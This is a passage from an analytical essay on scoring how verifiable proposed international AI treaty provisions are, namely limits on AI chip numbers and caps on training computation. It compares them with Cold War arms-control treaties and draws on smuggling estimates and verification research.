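Suppose they score 20 provisions and agree on the class of 14, or 70 per cent. Some of this agreement would occur by chance. If one scorer rates 8 provisions high, 6 middle and 6 low, and the other rates 6 high, 8 middle and 6 low, random assignment in those proportions would produce agreement of (8 × 6 + 6 × 8 + 6 × 6) / 400 = 33 per cent. Cohen's kappa, a standard statistic for this purpose, compares the agreement above chance with the most that was possible:

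κ = (0.70 − 0.33) / (1 − 0.33) ≈ 0.55

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. The estimate from only 20 provisions is rough, with a 95 per cent interval of about 0.25 to 0.85. Weighted kappa suits ordered classes because it treats a disagreement between high and low as worse than one between high and middle. Krippendorff's alpha, a related statistic, can handle more than two scorers and missing scores.

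High agreement doesn't make the scores correct, since people who have read the same report may share its mistakes. The 1979 report by the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence recommended competing analyses of important questions about Soviet weapons, drawing on a full range of expert opinion. In 1992, the committee praised an intelligence estimate on START I for openly discussing the differences between agencies. A forecaster can follow this example by choosing scorers with different backgrounds, such as a chip engineer and a former inspector, and keeping the scores they gave before any discussion.

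Some disagreements come from unstated assumptions, such as how hard a violator will try to hide, and a common rule can remove these. The senators who assessed SALT II gave grades for "current Soviet practices" and warned that greater concealment could lower them. By contrast, the law on reports to Congress requires the Secretary of State to assume every form of concealment that the agreement doesn't expressly prohibit. The legal rule is better for scoring because a state that plans to cheat will probably change its habits. It also gives higher scores to provisions that prohibit concealment.

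Scorers also need to separate the ability to detect cheating from the likelihood that it will happen. Officials in 1992 were confident about START I partly because they thought Russia had neither the means nor the motive to cheat. The senators admitted that the same monitoring gaps would have worried them much more if the Soviet Union were still united and aggressive. That confidence was reasonable for judging the treaty, but it would distort a verifiability score. A forecaster who included Russia's motives in both the score and the forecast would count them twice.

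Hindsight is a similar problem. Everyone who scores the Biological Weapons Convention today knows that the Soviet Union broke it, and may give it a lower verifiability score for that reason. If scorers do this routinely, verifiability will seem to predict compliance even if it doesn't. Scorers should use only evidence from before a provision took effect, and ideally some of them should not know whether the parties complied, though this is hard to arrange for famous treaties.

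Scorers will still disagree sometimes, even with all these precautions. SIPRI's book observes that people agree fairly easily on what the evidence shows and much less easily on what it means. In 1963, each government chose its preferred number of inspections by deciding how much doubt it could accept. Daley notes that neither side got its number from a technical expert. Scorers can avoid part of this dispute by rating only the chance of detection, not whether it is good enough. Where they still differ, the forecast should reflect the disagreement. If two of three scorers put a provision in the middle class and one puts it in the low class, the forecast can weight those classes two-thirds and one-third.

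### How scores change over time

Ballistic missiles became much easier to verify within a decade. In 1964, the United States and the Soviet Union tried to negotiate a freeze on them. American intelligence had identified the main Soviet space launch sites by 1962, but the Soviet space programme used the same boosters and launch facilities as the missile force. According to Vaynman and Volpe, the United States asked for extensive inspections of missile and space sites, the Soviet Union refused, and the talks failed.

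By the early 1970s, space rockets had grown larger and flew from well-known sites with extensive support buildings, while the Soviet Union was putting its missiles in hardened underground silos. American intelligence analysts easily told the two apart in a 1971 estimate. During the SALT negotiations of that decade, the United States stopped demanding inspections, and the two countries agreed to limit long-range missiles.

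On the five-item sheet, the freeze proposed in 1964 might score 2 for trace, 0 for distinguishability, 0 for access, and 1 each for timing and undeclared activity. Its total of 4 would normally put it in the middle class, but the zero for distinguishability puts it in the low class. A limit on missiles in silos in the early 1970s might score 1 for undeclared activity and 2 on every other item, for a total of 9, which puts it in the high class.

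Vaynman and Volpe argue that the rockets themselves had changed, though they accept that satellites helped states monitor compliance. Other researchers have credited better satellites with making agreements possible. The 1971 estimate, however, attributed the difference to separate boosters and launch facilities, and American satellites could already see the launch sites nine years earlier. If Vaynman and Volpe are right, better cameras alone would not have saved the 1964 freeze. This suggests that negotiators can sometimes raise a score by requiring states to keep permitted and forbidden activities apart, even without better sensors.

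A provision's score can also fall while the treaty is in force, even if the text does not change. The Outer Space Treaty of 1967 prohibits nuclear weapons in orbit. It had no verification provisions because American officials thought US intelligence could tell harmless satellites from weapons. A few years later, breaches had become harder to recognise because new spacecraft could manoeuvre, dock and serve several purposes. The Soviet Union came to fear that the American Space Shuttle could drop a nuclear weapon on Moscow.

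Different developments may raise and lower an AI provision's score at the same time. Baker and colleagues expect that violators could get around the chip-based layers until researchers make substantial progress, whereas whistleblower programmes and interviews need relatively little preparation. A provision could therefore gain points as the hardware becomes available. Koopmanschap and Barten warn that dangerous capabilities may come to require less computation. If states lowered their limits in response, verifiers would have to find smaller sites, and the score for undeclared activity could drop.

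For this reason, each AI provision needs two scores, one assuming today's tools and one for a stated date, such as December 2031. The later score comes with a list of what has to happen first: who pays for the devices, who installs them and which states let them in. Harack and colleagues' paired ratings are a good model, provided that nobody treats the later rating as a prediction that this work will be done. Scorers rate past provisions on the tools that existed when each obligation took effect, so today's score is the fair comparison for an AI provision that would take effect soon. The later score is better only if the treaty postpones the obligation until the new tools are working.

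## Limits on the number of AI chips

The limit on AI chips is the obligation in the 2025 draft that most resembles the treaties that counted missiles. Scher and colleagues measure chips in H100-equivalents, each equal to the computing capacity of one Nvidia H100 AI chip. A state would have to put every set of chips above 16 H100-equivalents in a facility declared to the treaty's technical body, where other states could monitor the chips. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025. Owners could keep smaller sets elsewhere if they did not network them together or move them to defeat monitoring.

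The number 16 comes from the draft's limits on training. Under realistic but optimistic assumptions, 16 H100s would take about a week to perform 10²² FLOP, the draft's threshold for approval, and two years to reach 10²⁴ FLOP, its upper limit. Hobbyists could therefore keep their hardware, but a prohibited training run outside the monitored sites would be impractical.

A looser rule, invented here for comparison, would require each state to declare every cluster of more than 10,000 H100-equivalents and to keep its chips in such clusters within an agreed total. Verifiers would have to find only sites with more than 10,000 chips, whereas the stricter rule requires them to find sites with 17. Scher and colleagues think that sites with 100,000 chips are easy to find and those with 10,000 probably fairly easy. They are unsure about 1,000, and expect the search to become quite difficult below 100.

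### How states would count chips

Chips that manufacturers have not yet sold are much easier to count than chips already in use. Few factories can make advanced AI chips or the high-bandwidth memory that goes with them, so verifiers could record each chip as it left the factory and follow it to a declared site. Under the draft, states would halt production wherever verifiers could not track chips this way. Even outsiders can estimate output reasonably well. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI hardware, estimates it from Nvidia's revenue and chip prices. It then compares the result with Nvidia's statement that it had shipped 7 million chips of its two main recent generations by October 2025.

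The search for chips already sold begins with several years of sales records, but the first buyer may have resold or moved them. The draft gives states 120 days to locate all clusters above the limit and bring them into declared facilities, but in an appendix Scher and colleagues expect the search for clusters of 16 to 100 chips to continue into the second year. A state that did its best could therefore be in breach for more than a year, and a forecaster would have to decide in advance whether that counts as a failure.

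The old stock's share of total computing power shrinks as new chips are sold. According to Epoch AI, the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. If the whole stock grew at that rate, chips sold before registration began would make up 40 per cent of total computing power after one year and 16 per cent after two. But a treaty that limited chips would presumably slow this growth. Scher and colleagues also point out that the risk depends on the absolute number of unmonitored chips, which stays the same however many new ones states register.

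Each state would submit a register listing the location, type, quantity and, where available, serial numbers of its chips, and would update it at least every 90 days. The state would also give 14 days' notice before moving any chips. Broken chips would stay on the register until inspectors certified their destruction, because an owner could otherwise report working chips as scrap.

Inspectors can check a declared site by looking up the serial numbers of a random sample of chips rather than every chip. If 3 per cent of the chips in the building are missing from the register, a sample of 100 has about a 95 per cent chance (1 − 0.97¹⁰⁰) of including at least one of them. Sampling cannot reveal chips in a building that inspectors don't know about.

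Remote location checks could reduce the need for visits. In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart describe chips that reply to messages from servers around the world. No signal travels faster than light, which covers 300 kilometres in a millisecond, so a chip whose reply arrives 10 milliseconds after the server sends its message must be within 1,500 kilometres. Replies to several servers narrow the area further. The weak point is the secret key that identifies the chip. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *Summary* of this work warns that a well-resourced attacker could extract the key from a current chip and fake its location. Inspectors with cameras could start almost immediately, but they would need access to the building.

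American lawmakers are considering similar methods against smuggling. The Chip Security Act, a bill that may become part of this year's defence legislation, would require companies to track exported AI chips through inspections, company attestations or location signals, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Rep. Foster Chip-Tracking Mandates Were Feasible, Report Says* (2026). An industry group that includes Nvidia has called the requirements "potentially infeasible", but Bill Foster, a congressman who cosponsors the bill, says Nvidia's representatives told him privately that the company could meet them. In *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (2026), Rehman, a blogger who disclaims any legal experience, points out that the March 2026 version lists on-site audits as only one option and describes them as "periodic", so owners might know when to move their chips elsewhere.

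Monitoring electricity use helps only with large sites. An H100 draws 700 watts, so 10,000 of them need 7 megawatts before cooling. Sixteen need about 11 kilowatts, roughly as much as a home charger for an electric car. Scher and colleagues rate power monitoring as very useful for international verification at 10,000 chips, but list no use for it at 1,000 or below. At 16 chips, they give their highest ratings to mandatory reporting, sales records, black-market monitoring and whistleblowers.

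### Smuggled and missing chips

Most evidence on how well anyone can track chips after sale comes from American export controls, which have restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022. The think tank Center for a New American Security (CNAS, 2025) estimated that smugglers moved between 10,000 and several hundred thousand chips to China in 2024, with a median of about 140,000. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) gave a median estimate of 660,000 H100-equivalents smuggled by the end of 2025, with a 90 per cent interval from 290,000 to 1.6 million. That median is about 3 per cent of the world's stock and a third of China's.

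Epoch AI estimated the total in two ways. On the export side, it took public allegations covering nearly 300,000 H100-equivalents, discounted them for false or exaggerated claims, and scaled up the rest to account for undetected smuggling. On the Chinese side, it multiplied the number of sellers by the volume each was likely to handle. The medians were 530,000 and 700,000. This agreement is encouraging, but both methods depend heavily on guesses about unseen trade. The export estimate assumes that journalists and authorities have detected about a quarter of the smuggling, a figure influenced by detection rates for tax evasion and corporate fraud. The similarity to the CNAS estimate adds little confirmation because Epoch AI borrowed part of the CNAS model.

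Trade statistics provide a separate check. *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia* (Juniewicz) found that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024–25, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports. Investigators can use such a mismatch to decide where to look, but it doesn't show where the servers are now. They can sometimes trace the hardware itself. *Restricted NVIDIA chips were installed at a Chinese data center* (Bonifacic, 2026) reported that Bloomberg had traced one restricted server rack in a Chinese data centre to its manufacturer.

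Megaspeed, a Singapore company that rents out AI servers, is an example of how hard it can be to count even one customer's chips. It reportedly imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips between 2023 and November 2025. Nvidia audited the company in late 2025 and found about 86,000, but later said it had identified "substantially" all of them, according to *What’s going on with Jensen Huang, Megaspeed, and export controls?* (Grunewald, 2026). Nvidia told US officials it had visited eight data centre operators, but two of them said they did not have Megaspeed's servers. Megaspeed denies smuggling. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, told senators in December 2026 that Nvidia had stopped selling to Megaspeed after Megaspeed appeared unwilling to let staff inspect some boxed equipment, according to *Nvidia halted Megaspeed sales after chip checks* (IANS, 2026). At the same hearing, he said he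 believed computers with Nvidia chips were being smuggled into China, according to *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security* (Mollman, 2026).

Accounting errors, as well as smuggling, could make a chip register inaccurate. In April 2026, Epoch AI corrected an error in its public count of chip owners that had inflated the world total by about 1 million H100-equivalents, or 5 per cent. The error was larger than Epoch AI's median estimate of all the chips smuggled to China. Governments could demand better records than Epoch AI has, but a gap of a few per cent between production and registers could still be either a secret programme or an accounting error.

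How much such a gap matters depends on the rule. A state could divide 660,000 H100-equivalents into about 39,000 clusters of 17, each in breach of the 16-chip rule. Under the ceiling, it could build at most 65 large clusters from the same chips, and each would need its own large supply of power.

The smuggling estimates are better evidence about how well chips can be tracked than about how China would treat a limit it had accepted. The smugglers are evading American law, and the trade is legal inside China, so the Chinese government has had little reason to stop it. Under a treaty, it would have to look for these chips itself. If it chose to hide them, verifiers would have to find chips concealed by the state as well as by a network of traders.

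### Scores for the two rules

On the five-item sheet, with today's tools, the two rules might score as follows:

| Item | 16-chip rule | Ceiling on large clusters |
|---|---|---|
| Trace | 1: sales records and a few servers | 2: large buildings, power lines and waste heat |
| Distinguishability | 1: inspectors must see the hardware | 1: inspectors must see the hardware |
| Access | 1: challenge inspections, but not of every building | 1: counting at declared sites, within limits |
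| Timing | 1: each cluster is slow, but a state could link many | 2: others can see a large site during construction |
| Undeclared activity | 0: no good way to find small clusters | 2: intelligence services can probably find sites this large |
| Total | 4 | 8 |
| Class | Middle | High |

Both totals are at the edge of a class. A scorer who thought a state could disguise a 10,000-chip cluster as a factory would take a point off the ceiling's score, moving it to the middle class. Scher and colleagues suggest inspecting all aluminium smelters for this reason, because smelters use similar amounts of power. A scorer who thought governments would refuse searches of private premises would put the 16-chip rule in the low class. The four-point difference between the rules is more robust, because it comes mainly from the size of the sites.

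The ceiling is easier to verify because it prohibits less. A state could comply with it while running any number of clusters of 9,000 chips, and Scher and Thiergart expect advances in distributed training to let many data centres work as one. Partly for this reason, they prefer tracking chips to searching for secret data centres. The location of chips is also a poor guide to who uses them. Megaspeed rented servers in South-East Asia to Alibaba and other Chinese companies, which American rules generally allow. Grunewald estimates that smuggled and remotely accessed chips together probably make up almost half of China's AI computing power. A state could therefore comply with a ceiling at home while using more chips abroad, unless the ceiling also counted rented chips.

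Better technology could raise the score of the 16-chip rule by December 2031. If location checks worked without visits and resisted tampering, the access score might rise to 2 and the undeclared activity score to 1, for a total of 6. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that developing mechanisms able to withstand a competent state afraid of being caught would take two to five years, and they expect fitting them to existing chips to take one or two more. States would also have to install them on chips from every manufacturer, including Chinese ones. Owners could still keep chips hidden by declining to install the update.

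Progress in algorithms could lower the score over the same period. Scher and colleagues cite a trend in which the computation needed to reach a given AI capability falls threefold each year. If that continued, keeping the same protection would require lowering the limit from 16 chips to about 5 after one year, 2 after two years and less than one after three. The ceiling's 10,000-chip threshold would have to fall to about 370 in three years, well into the range where sites become hard to find.

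### Whether AI chips can be told apart

Vaynman and Volpe's coding suggests that both scores are too high. They left semiconductors and high-performance computers out of their main dataset, but quickly coded both as having low distinguishability and high integration. They call this combination the "dead zone", where inspectors need close access but would learn too much from it, and they think the prospects for arms control there are dim. A scorer who fully accepted this coding would give both rules 0 for distinguishability, which would put them in the low class.

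This coding is weaker evidence than Vaynman and Volpe's ratings of 24 weapons technologies. They offer the coding as an illustration, and note that states had little to gain from limiting most of the excluded technologies. So the lack of past agreements on semiconductors doesn't show that states tried to limit them and failed because they couldn't verify the limits.

The first half of the coding doesn't apply to specialised AI chips if the rule covers all of them. Semiconductors as a group include the cheap parts in cars and washing machines, whereas an H100 costs around $31,000, comes from a narrow supply chain and sits in a recognisable server, so an inspector who can see the hardware can identify it. A limit on the total number of chips applies whether a chip serves a hospital or an army, so inspectors needn't find out which. If a treaty permits some uses and prohibits others, inspectors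 need to know what the chips compute, which is a problem for caps on training.

The definition is still hard to apply to borderline chips. In its summary, MIRI treats most ordinary processors and graphics cards as too weak to need monitoring, but says that states would have to revise this as algorithms improved. Newer chips also count for more than older ones. In the largest smuggling case in Epoch AI's list, about 80,000 chips amounted to 141,000 H100-equivalents. Inspectors would therefore have to identify each chip's model as well as count the chips, and states would have to agree how much each new model should count.

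AI chips are highly integrated, since companies, universities and armed forces all use them, and one data centre may serve many customers. Scher and colleagues ask states to avoid housing AI chips with unrelated computers, and compare this to START I, which kept long-range missiles away from space-launch sites. They accept that separating the hardware might not be worth the trouble, because owners often mix it today. High integration is a good reason to leave the access score at 1 for both rules. It is a bigger problem for the 16-chip rule, because inspectors might need to enter almost any office or laboratory.

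### Past limits on counted weapons

The ceiling resembles past limits on objects that states declared and others counted. Four of these are the reductions in long-range nuclear forces under START I and New START, the elimination of missiles under the INF Treaty, and the destruction of declared stockpiles under the Chemical Weapons Convention. Their records over the first ten years, starting when each treaty took effect, were as follows:

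| Provision | First ten years | Hidden breach | Open abandonment |
|---|---|---|---|
| START I: reduce long-range forces | 1994–2004 | None known | None |
| New START: reduce long-range forces | 2011–2021 | None known | None |
| INF Treaty: eliminate and ban intermediate-range missiles | 1988–1998 | None known | None |
| Chemical Weapons Convention: destroy declared stockpiles | 1997–2007 | None known | None, after agreed extensions |

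The starting date matters because START I and New START each gave the parties seven years to reach the final limits. If the ten years began only after those seven, neither treaty would have lasted the full ten.

START I survived a later dispute because both sides wanted it to. In 2007, Russia tested a version of an existing missile with several warheads, although the treaty did not allow adding warheads to existing types. Russia declared it a new type, the RS-24. Podvig and Woolf (2019) write in *Monitoring, Verification, & Compliance Resolution in US-Russian Arms Control* that this would normally count as a violation, possibly a militarily significant one. The United States did not pursue it, and agreed that Russia would mark the new missile's container with a red box so inspectors could tell it from the old one. The formal record therefore shows no breach, even though Russia did not hide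 what it had done.

The United States and Russia completed the reductions under New START in 2018 and extended the treaty in 2021. The Congressional Research Service's *Arms Control and Nonproliferation* (2023) notes that Russia later announced it would no longer take part in the treaty's verification and consultation. Russia said it would continue to observe the numerical limits. A forecaster who treats verification as a separate provision would record that Russia openly abandoned it after the first ten years, while the limits remained in place.

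Under the INF Treaty, the United States and the Soviet Union had eliminated all their declared missiles by 1991, and inspections ended in 2001. In 2014, the United States first publicly accused Russia of a hidden breach. The alleged breach came after inspections had stopped, which is consistent with verification deterring cheating, but continued inspections might not have settled the dispute. Podvig and Woolf note that the inspections were designed to confirm the removal of missiles that existed in the 1980s, not to check the range of new ones. AI chips change much faster than missiles, so a treaty on chips would sooner face new hardware that its inspections were not designed to check.

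The difference between declared and undeclared stock is clearest for chemical weapons. The convention required members to destroy declared weapons by 2007, and members extended the deadline to 2012 for the United States and Russia, as the treaty allowed. Both missed the later date, openly and under inspection. Russia finished in 2017 and the United States in 2023. Some states hid weapons that they should have declared. Libya joined in 2004 and kept part of its stockpile secret until a new government disclosed it in 2011. Syria joined in 2013, and investigators from the convention's organisation later concluded that its air force had used sarin in 2017.

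The duty to declare every chemical weapon is the better match for the 16-chip rule, because in both cases a state can comply fully at its declared sites and break the rule elsewhere. Libya hid chemical weapons during the convention's first ten years, although a count made in 2007 could not have included this violation. A forecaster who matched the 16-chip rule to the destruction of declared stockpiles would start from too favourable a compliance record.

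START I is an imperfect match even for the ceiling on AI chips. It limited each side to 1,600 missiles and bombers, so a 3 per cent error would be 48 of them. The same error in the world's stock of AI chips would be hundreds of thousands of H100-equivalents. Private companies own most of the chips and can rent, resell or relocate them, whereas the missiles belonged to armed forces. Chips also have a commercial market that rewards smugglers, which long-range missiles did not.

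Limits on large, visible objects do not guarantee compliance either. In the early 1980s, the United States detected a huge radar under construction near Krasnoyarsk in Siberia, where the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty did not allow one of that type. The Soviet Union said it was for tracking objects in space. Podvig and Woolf think its builders chose the site for convenience and that it had little military value, but the Soviet Union did not agree to dismantle it until 1989, six years after the United States first raised the matter. A government that exceeded a ceiling on AI chips could similarly build a data centre in plain view and keep it running for years while disputing its purpose.

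## Caps on the size of training runs

Inspectors who count chips do not learn what the chips compute, so the 2025 draft by Scher and colleagues also limits training directly. It would prohibit any run above 10²⁴ FLOP. For a run between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP, a state would submit the code, the data and an estimate of the total computation in advance, and American and Chinese inspectors at the site would have to approve the run in writing. The treaty's technical body could ask for copies of the model or pause the run. Runs below 10²² FLOP would need no permission.

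A separate limit of 10²³ FLOP covers post-training, which is any training of a model after its initial training. For models that exist before the agreement takes effect, all later training counts as post-training. By mid-2025, developers had trained between 50 and 100 models with more than 10²⁴ FLOP and had published many of them. The draft can't stop people from using these models, so it limits how much they can modify them.

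Scher and colleagues would prefer to limit what models can do, but nobody can confidently predict a model's abilities before training it. Computation is easier to define. For a language model, a common estimate is:

FLOP ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

Parameters are the numbers training adjusts, and tokens are the pieces of text the model processes during training. Training a model with 70 billion parameters reaches 10²⁴ FLOP after about 2.4 trillion tokens. An inspector can count a finished model's parameters but can't determine from the model how many tokens it was trained on, so evidence of the token count has to come from the training run itself.

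### How long a prohibited run takes

An H100 can perform up to 9.9 × 10¹⁴ operations a second at 16-bit precision, but training uses only part of this capacity. If each chip performs 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, the time for a run is:

Time in seconds = total FLOP / (number of chips × 4 × 10¹⁴)

A run of 10²⁴ FLOP therefore takes 1,000 chips about 29 days and 16 chips about five years. Scher and colleagues give a figure of two years for 16 chips, but they assume 8-bit arithmetic, which roughly doubles a chip's speed, and 50 per cent use of the chips' capacity.

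| H100s | 10²³ FLOP | 10²⁴ FLOP | 10²⁷ FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 6 months | 5 years | 5,000 years |
| 100 | 29 days | 9.5 months | 790 years |
| 1,000 | 3 days | 29 days | 79 years |
| 10,000 | 7 hours | 3 days | 8 years |
| 100,000 | 42 minutes | 7 hours | 9.5 months |

A site with 10,000 chips is large enough for satellites to find, but it can finish a prohibited run in three days. A site with 1,000 chips needs a month and is much harder to find. According to Koopmanschap and Barten, its cooling equipment looks like that of a hospital, hotel or supermarket. A thousand H100s need about one megawatt, and a program they cite for recognising data centres in satellite images missed every site below 10 megawatts in its test sample, though it found every site above that size.

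The post-training limit is even weaker. The 16 H100s that anyone may keep outside monitored facilities could exceed 10²³ FLOP in six months, or in 73 days under the faster assumptions. A state could therefore break this limit without having any site it had to declare.

Other proposals set much higher caps. Koopmanschap and Barten list one at 10²⁵ FLOP and two at 10²⁷. A run above 10²⁷ would occupy 100,000 chips for most of a year, which would give verifiers a large site and plenty of time. But a cap at 10²⁷ would permit runs a thousand times larger than the 2025 draft does.

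### Declared runs, known data centres and hidden ones

A state could break the cap by understating the size of a declared run, carrying out an undeclared run in a known data centre, or training in a hidden data centre. Baker and colleagues divide verification along the same lines. Verifiers have to establish that declared runs are as described and comply with the rules, that the owners of known data centres have accounted for all their computation, and that no hidden data centres exist.

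Accounting for the work of known data centres is difficult because the cap is low relative to their capacity. A run of 10²⁴ FLOP takes about 29,000 chip-days. A data centre with 100,000 chips could supply that by diverting 1 per cent of them for a month, so verifiers would have to account for more than 99 per cent of its work. Baker and colleagues designed their methods for uses of thousands of chips over several months. At the rate assumed above, 2,000 chips running for 90 days perform about 6 × 10²⁴ FLOP, six times the cap. Even if the methods worked as intended, they could miss a run slightly above 10²⁴ FLOP.

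A state that plans to cheat will choose the method least likely to be detected. Suppose verifiers would catch a false declaration with probability 0.9, an undeclared run in a known data centre with probability 0.8 and a hidden data centre with probability 0.3. The overall chance of detection is then about 0.3. Raising the 0.9 to 0.99 would not change it, because extra checks help only if they cover the method the state would use.

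That route is probably the hidden data centre. Koopmanschap and Barten cite research that traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million AI chips to the companies that owned them. Investigators could probably trace many of the rest, but about a million might remain unaccounted for. About a thousand of those would be enough to complete a prohibited training run within a month.

Verifiers have a crude fallback at known sites. If the technical body could not confirm that chips were doing only permitted work, the draft would require the owner to switch them off, and inspectors would check that they stayed off. This would work with today's tools, but it would sacrifice the ordinary uses of AI the draft is meant to preserve.

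### Six layers and their readiness

The six layers that Baker and colleagues propose would work as follows:

1. **Security features in the chips.** A feature called secure boot makes a chip start only with approved system software. That software could sign a certificate recording the code and data behind each model. Another feature, Confidential Computing, can run an agreed test on a secret model and release only the result.
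2. **Network taps.** Devices would copy a random sample of the data passing between chips, so that verifiers could compare it with the declared work.
3. **Analogue sensors.** Devices would measure power use and similar quantities to estimate how much computation took place. Verifiers would also repeat random segments of a declared run on trusted computers, to see whether they got the same result.
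4. **Whistleblower programmes.** Staff would have regular contact with verifiers, a confidential way to report a breach and perhaps a financial reward for doing so.
5. **Interviews.** Verifiers would question staff within an agreed scope and look for inconsistencies.
6. **National intelligence.** States would use their own agents, intercepted communications and hacking.

Only the last three are close to ready, because they need no new hardware and states have long experience with them. But they are less reliable when few people know about a breach. OpenAI listed 287 contributors to GPT-4, and Google DeepMind listed 1,254 for Gemini. A run slightly above 10²⁴ FLOP is much smaller, so a government could probably carry it out with fewer people. Baker and colleagues also expect the number of people needed to fall as AI takes over more of the engineering.

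Several chip companies already offer or plan versions of Confidential Computing, but such features have a poor record. In 2020, a graduate student with a laptop broke an Intel security component that had a high security certification. Owners usually can't fix hardware flaws after manufacture, and replacing four million H100s at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion.

Network taps and sensors could be added to existing chips, which avoids part of this problem. However, complete network coverage would require manufacturers to redesign the equipment closest to the chips, and sensors have a margin of error that could conceal a small run. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes a way to record a cluster's traffic as raw evidence of how its owner used it. This would help with declared runs and known data centres, but the paper does not cover hidden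 ones.

*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), a wider survey, found the same pattern when it rated many technical mechanisms for feasibility and for usefulness in a treaty. Most of the mechanisms well suited to treaty verification still needed research or were speculative, and those that governments could deploy immediately were of limited use for a treaty.

### Training spread over many sites

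A developer can spread the chips for a training run across more than one building. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (2025) uses the term "compute structuring" for dividing a run into smaller workloads and carrying them out in parallel with different cloud providers, so that no provider sees a run above the threshold.

Owners could use the same method to evade the draft's limit on unmonitored chips. Sixty-three clusters of 16 H100s contain 1,008 chips and would have cost about $32 million in 2025. Working together without loss, they would reach 10²⁴ FLOP in 29 days, or in 57 days if coordination over the internet halved their speed. The draft prohibits owners from linking clusters in this way, but each cluster would look lawful to an inspector who found only that one.

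Traffic between the sites might reveal the run. Chips in an ordinary data centre exchange data constantly during training, but methods that need less communication leave a fainter pattern. During the training of INTELLECT-1, which used computers connected over the internet, the sites synchronised only once every 38 minutes. Developers could lengthen or vary the interval to hide the pattern. Progress in these methods would also weaken one of the draft's simpler safeguards, which is to connect chips with cables fast enough to run a model but too slow to train one.

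Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI's power problem?* outlines a 10-gigawatt training run across a dozen sites thousands of kilometres apart, but expects developers to build much larger single sites first. That forecast is about companies that want cheap and convenient training, and a government trying to evade a cap would accept more inconvenience.

In *The Closing Window*, Barnett (2026) writes that states could respond by limiting the memory of unmonitored clusters, lowering the 16-chip limit, asking internet providers to look for suspicious transfers or assigning the search to intelligence agencies. A lower chip limit would mean more intrusive searches, though, and Barnett notes that a competent adversary might fool the internet providers.

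### Better algorithms and an obsolete cap

Researchers keep finding ways to reach the same capability with less computation. If the requirement falls by a factor *r* each year, the time it takes to fall a hundredfold is:

*t* = ln 100 / ln *r*

Scher and colleagues use a factor of three, which gives about 4.2 years. If a dangerous capability requires 10²⁶ FLOP when the treaty takes effect, a developer could reach it 4.2 years later with a run that the cap allows. By then, a model that originally required 10²⁴ FLOP would need only 10²², which 16 unmonitored chips can perform in 18 days.

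Newer estimates are mostly higher. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) found that the computation needed to reach a given capability falls between twofold and 400-fold a year, with a median of about tenfold, though the paper describes its method as quite unreliable. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* fitted a trend for each level of capability, using the models that had reached that level with less computation than any earlier model. The average of these trends depends on subjective weights for the levels, and the median is considerably lower.

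| Estimate | Yearly reduction | Time for a hundredfold reduction |
|---|---|---|
| Figure used by Scher and colleagues | 3-fold | 4.2 years |
| *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, median | 10-fold | 2.0 years |
| MIRI, median | 16-fold | 1.7 years |
| MIRI, weighted average | 60-fold | 1.1 years |

These rates may not continue under a treaty. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) argues that much of the measured progress came from the growth of training runs. Two innovations could account for most of the gains between 2017 and 2023: the transformer, the design behind current language models, and a better balance between model size and training data. Both helped more in larger runs. If this is right, a cap that stopped runs from growing would also slow the gains in efficiency. The draft's restrictions on research would presumably slow them further. But progress can come in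 jumps. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the transformer alone reduced the computation required about sevenfold, which is nearly two years of progress at the threefold rate.

None of this is a breach. If every state stays below 10²⁴ FLOP for ten years, the parties have kept the provision, even if runs below the cap have become dangerous. A forecaster should therefore estimate two probabilities:

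P(kept and still useful) = P(kept) × P(still useful, if kept)

Multiplying invented values of 0.7 and 0.4 gives 0.28. A single forecast of whether the cap will "work" would not show that obsolescence is the larger problem here.

Besides improving their algorithms, developers can make the cap obsolete by letting some existing models compute for longer on each question, which gives better answers without a new training run. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* concludes that limits based only on training computation will need continuous adjustment and, eventually, tests of what models can do.

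Under the draft, the head of the technical body could change the thresholds immediately in an emergency, but the change would lapse after 30 days unless the Executive Council approved it. The United States and China would each have a veto.

If states lowered the cap threefold a year to keep it useful, it would be about 1.1 × 10²³ FLOP after two years, and 1,000 chips could exceed it in just over three days. After 4.2 years, it would be 10²² FLOP, which a cluster that nobody has to declare could easily reach. Barnett describes an end point where a single consumer graphics card can train a catastrophically dangerous model, and limits on computation would probably be unworkable by then. Baker and colleagues likewise doubt that verification can prevent access to a given capability indefinitely. They see it as a way to give states time to understand new capabilities and prepare defences before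 those capabilities spread.

### Scores for today and for December 2031

On the five-item sheet, the cap of 10²⁴ FLOP might score as follows. The later score assumes that governments pay for five years of work on chip security and attached devices, that owners install what that work produces, and that states track new chips throughout.

| Item | Today | December 2031 |
|---|---|---|
| Trace | 1: power use and records, but a run may last only days | 1: hidden sites still leave little evidence |
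| Distinguishability | 1: inspectors must be inside to compare declared and actual use | 2: chips or attached devices can report their use remotely |
| Access | 1: states would allow some inspections, but not of every site | 1: less intrusive checks, but military sites remain a problem |
| Timing | 0: a state can finish and copy a model before others react | 1: alerts during a run at known sites |
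| Undeclared activity | 0: no good way to find sites of 1,000 chips | 1: fewer untracked chips, so a large hidden stock is less likely |
| Total | 3 | 6 |
| Class | Low | Middle |

Today's total is one point below the middle class, so a scorer with more confidence in intelligence agencies could reasonably raise it into that class. A more sceptical scorer could give the cap 0 for distinguishability because the technical layers are not ready. Harack and colleagues' "No" for rules on computations in data centres supports the lower score. Their "Yes" after five years of effort is more favourable than a middle score, but a cap that 1,000 chips could break in a month is harder to check than such rules in general.

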